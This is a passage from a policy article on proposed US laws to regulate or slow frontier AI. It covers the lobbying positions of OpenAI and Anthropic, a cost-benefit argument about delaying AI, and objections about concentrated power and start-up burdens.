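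It is also far from certain to pass. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. The Sanders-Casar ban is even less likely to pass. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

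### What the companies ask for in private

Labs have sometimes asked lawmakers for less than their public warnings imply. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models but not let it "approve or block deployments". Three months later its chief scientist said the danger required broader intervention. Brockman has also donated to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. OpenAI says it does not direct the fund, and Transformer reports that Altman defended the donations as a way to "fight back" against competitors. Anthropic has backed a rival network that favours safety rules.

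Anthropic's record is better but uneven. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft and be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. He wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic then took a confidential draft bill to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws.

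The reported grounds for blocking a model do not include automated research. A model that helps a lab build a far more dangerous successor may pose no imminent risk, so the government could not use this power to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says the bill reflects proposals it has promoted openly since June. A narrow power is also easier to get through Congress and harder for a president to abuse. Amodei asked for legal speed limits in November, a month after the draft became public. The next test of his sincerity is whether Anthropic lobbies for the SAFE AI Act's power to set those limits.

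### The case against slowing down

Some people oppose a slowdown even if every country would join. AI may help to cure diseases, so a delay could lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, that delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. People who put the risk of extinction near 10 per cent will find a reduction of that size much easier to believe than people who think the risk is negligible.

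The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out the nonfatal suffering that AI might relieve, which would weaken that case. It assumes that slowing AI delays medicine by the same amount of time, but researchers could keep using existing models to look for drugs while labs waited to train more powerful ones, so the delay to medicine may be shorter.

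Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, worries more about power. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that people should open up self-improving AI and "democratize it as much as possible". Howard accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite, because it uses its best model for frontier research and tries to stop others from doing so. He argues that a lab that really wants to slow progress at the frontier should give everyone else access to its top model and agree not to use it for frontier research itself.

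This would certainly reduce the leader's advantage. But it would not stop progress at the frontier, contrary to Howard's claim, because a rival could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. His fear of concentrated power is harder to answer. A regulator that can decide which models exist could favour a president's friends, and a treaty that tracks every large group of chips would require intrusive surveillance. Independent evaluators and courts could limit such abuses, though they would also delay decisions that might be urgent.

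Small companies have a different complaint. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits in an earlier bipartisan bill could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill's penalty of $1 million per violation would also hurt a start-up far more than a large lab. Limiting audits to the most capable models would reduce this danger of regulatory capture. A common ceiling on capabilities would favour smaller companies, because they could keep catching up while the leaders waited at the ceiling.
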